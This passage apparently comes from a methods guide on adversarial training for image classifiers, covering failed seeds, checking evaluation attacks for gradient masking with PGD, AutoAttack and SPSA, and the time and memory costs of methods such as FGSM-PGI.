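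These calculations also assume that no run fails. On PathMNIST with WRN-28, TRADES averaged 56.96% natural accuracy with a standard deviation of 27.11 points. Those figures are consistent with two runs at about 76% and one that collapsed to 18.64%, none of them close to the average. If one run in five fails, an experiment with three seeds will miss the problem about half the time. Experimenters should report every run and count the failures separately.

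### Checking that the attacks work

The accuracy gap between two networks can vary widely with the attack used to test them. Adding Fakorede and colleagues' new loss term to Madry training raised the accuracy of WRN-34-10 by 0.45 points under PGD-20, 1.65 under AutoAttack and 2.54 under a PGD attack on the difference between logits.

Their results also show that ranking methods by PGD accuracy can put the wrong one first. MAIL, which weights images near the decision boundary differently, had the highest PGD-20 accuracy of the methods without adversarial weight perturbation, at 60.49%, but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, at 47.11%. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, reduced MAIL's accuracy to 59.25%. MAIL was the only method in that comparison whose accuracy was lower under SPSA than under PGD-20, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

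Measuring accuracy at several attack radii provides another check. A larger radius allows every image that a smaller one does, so accuracy under a good attack cannot rise with the radius. In *SORA*, an FGSM-trained network had 38.17% accuracy under FGSM at 3/255 and 91.33% at 5/255. The network had learned to resist particular step sizes, and PGD reduced its accuracy at 3/255 to 0.19%.

AutoAttack takes too long to run on every trial network, so most searches have to use PGD. It is sensible to run AutoAttack on the best few configurations before choosing between them. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM kept 18.84% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 1.90% under AutoAttack, so a search that relied on PGD-10 alone could use all its trials on networks with almost no robustness.

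### Counting time and memory

Training time alone can understate the compute a method needs because it leaves out memory. On Tiny ImageNet, Pan and Yao found that FGSM-PGI, which reuses earlier attacks as starting points, came within 0.2 points of the AutoAttack accuracy of Madry training with weight averaging. FGSM-PGI took 39% of the time but used four times the memory, 18.57 GB against 4.56 GB. Someone whose graphics processor has little memory might be able to run only the slower method.
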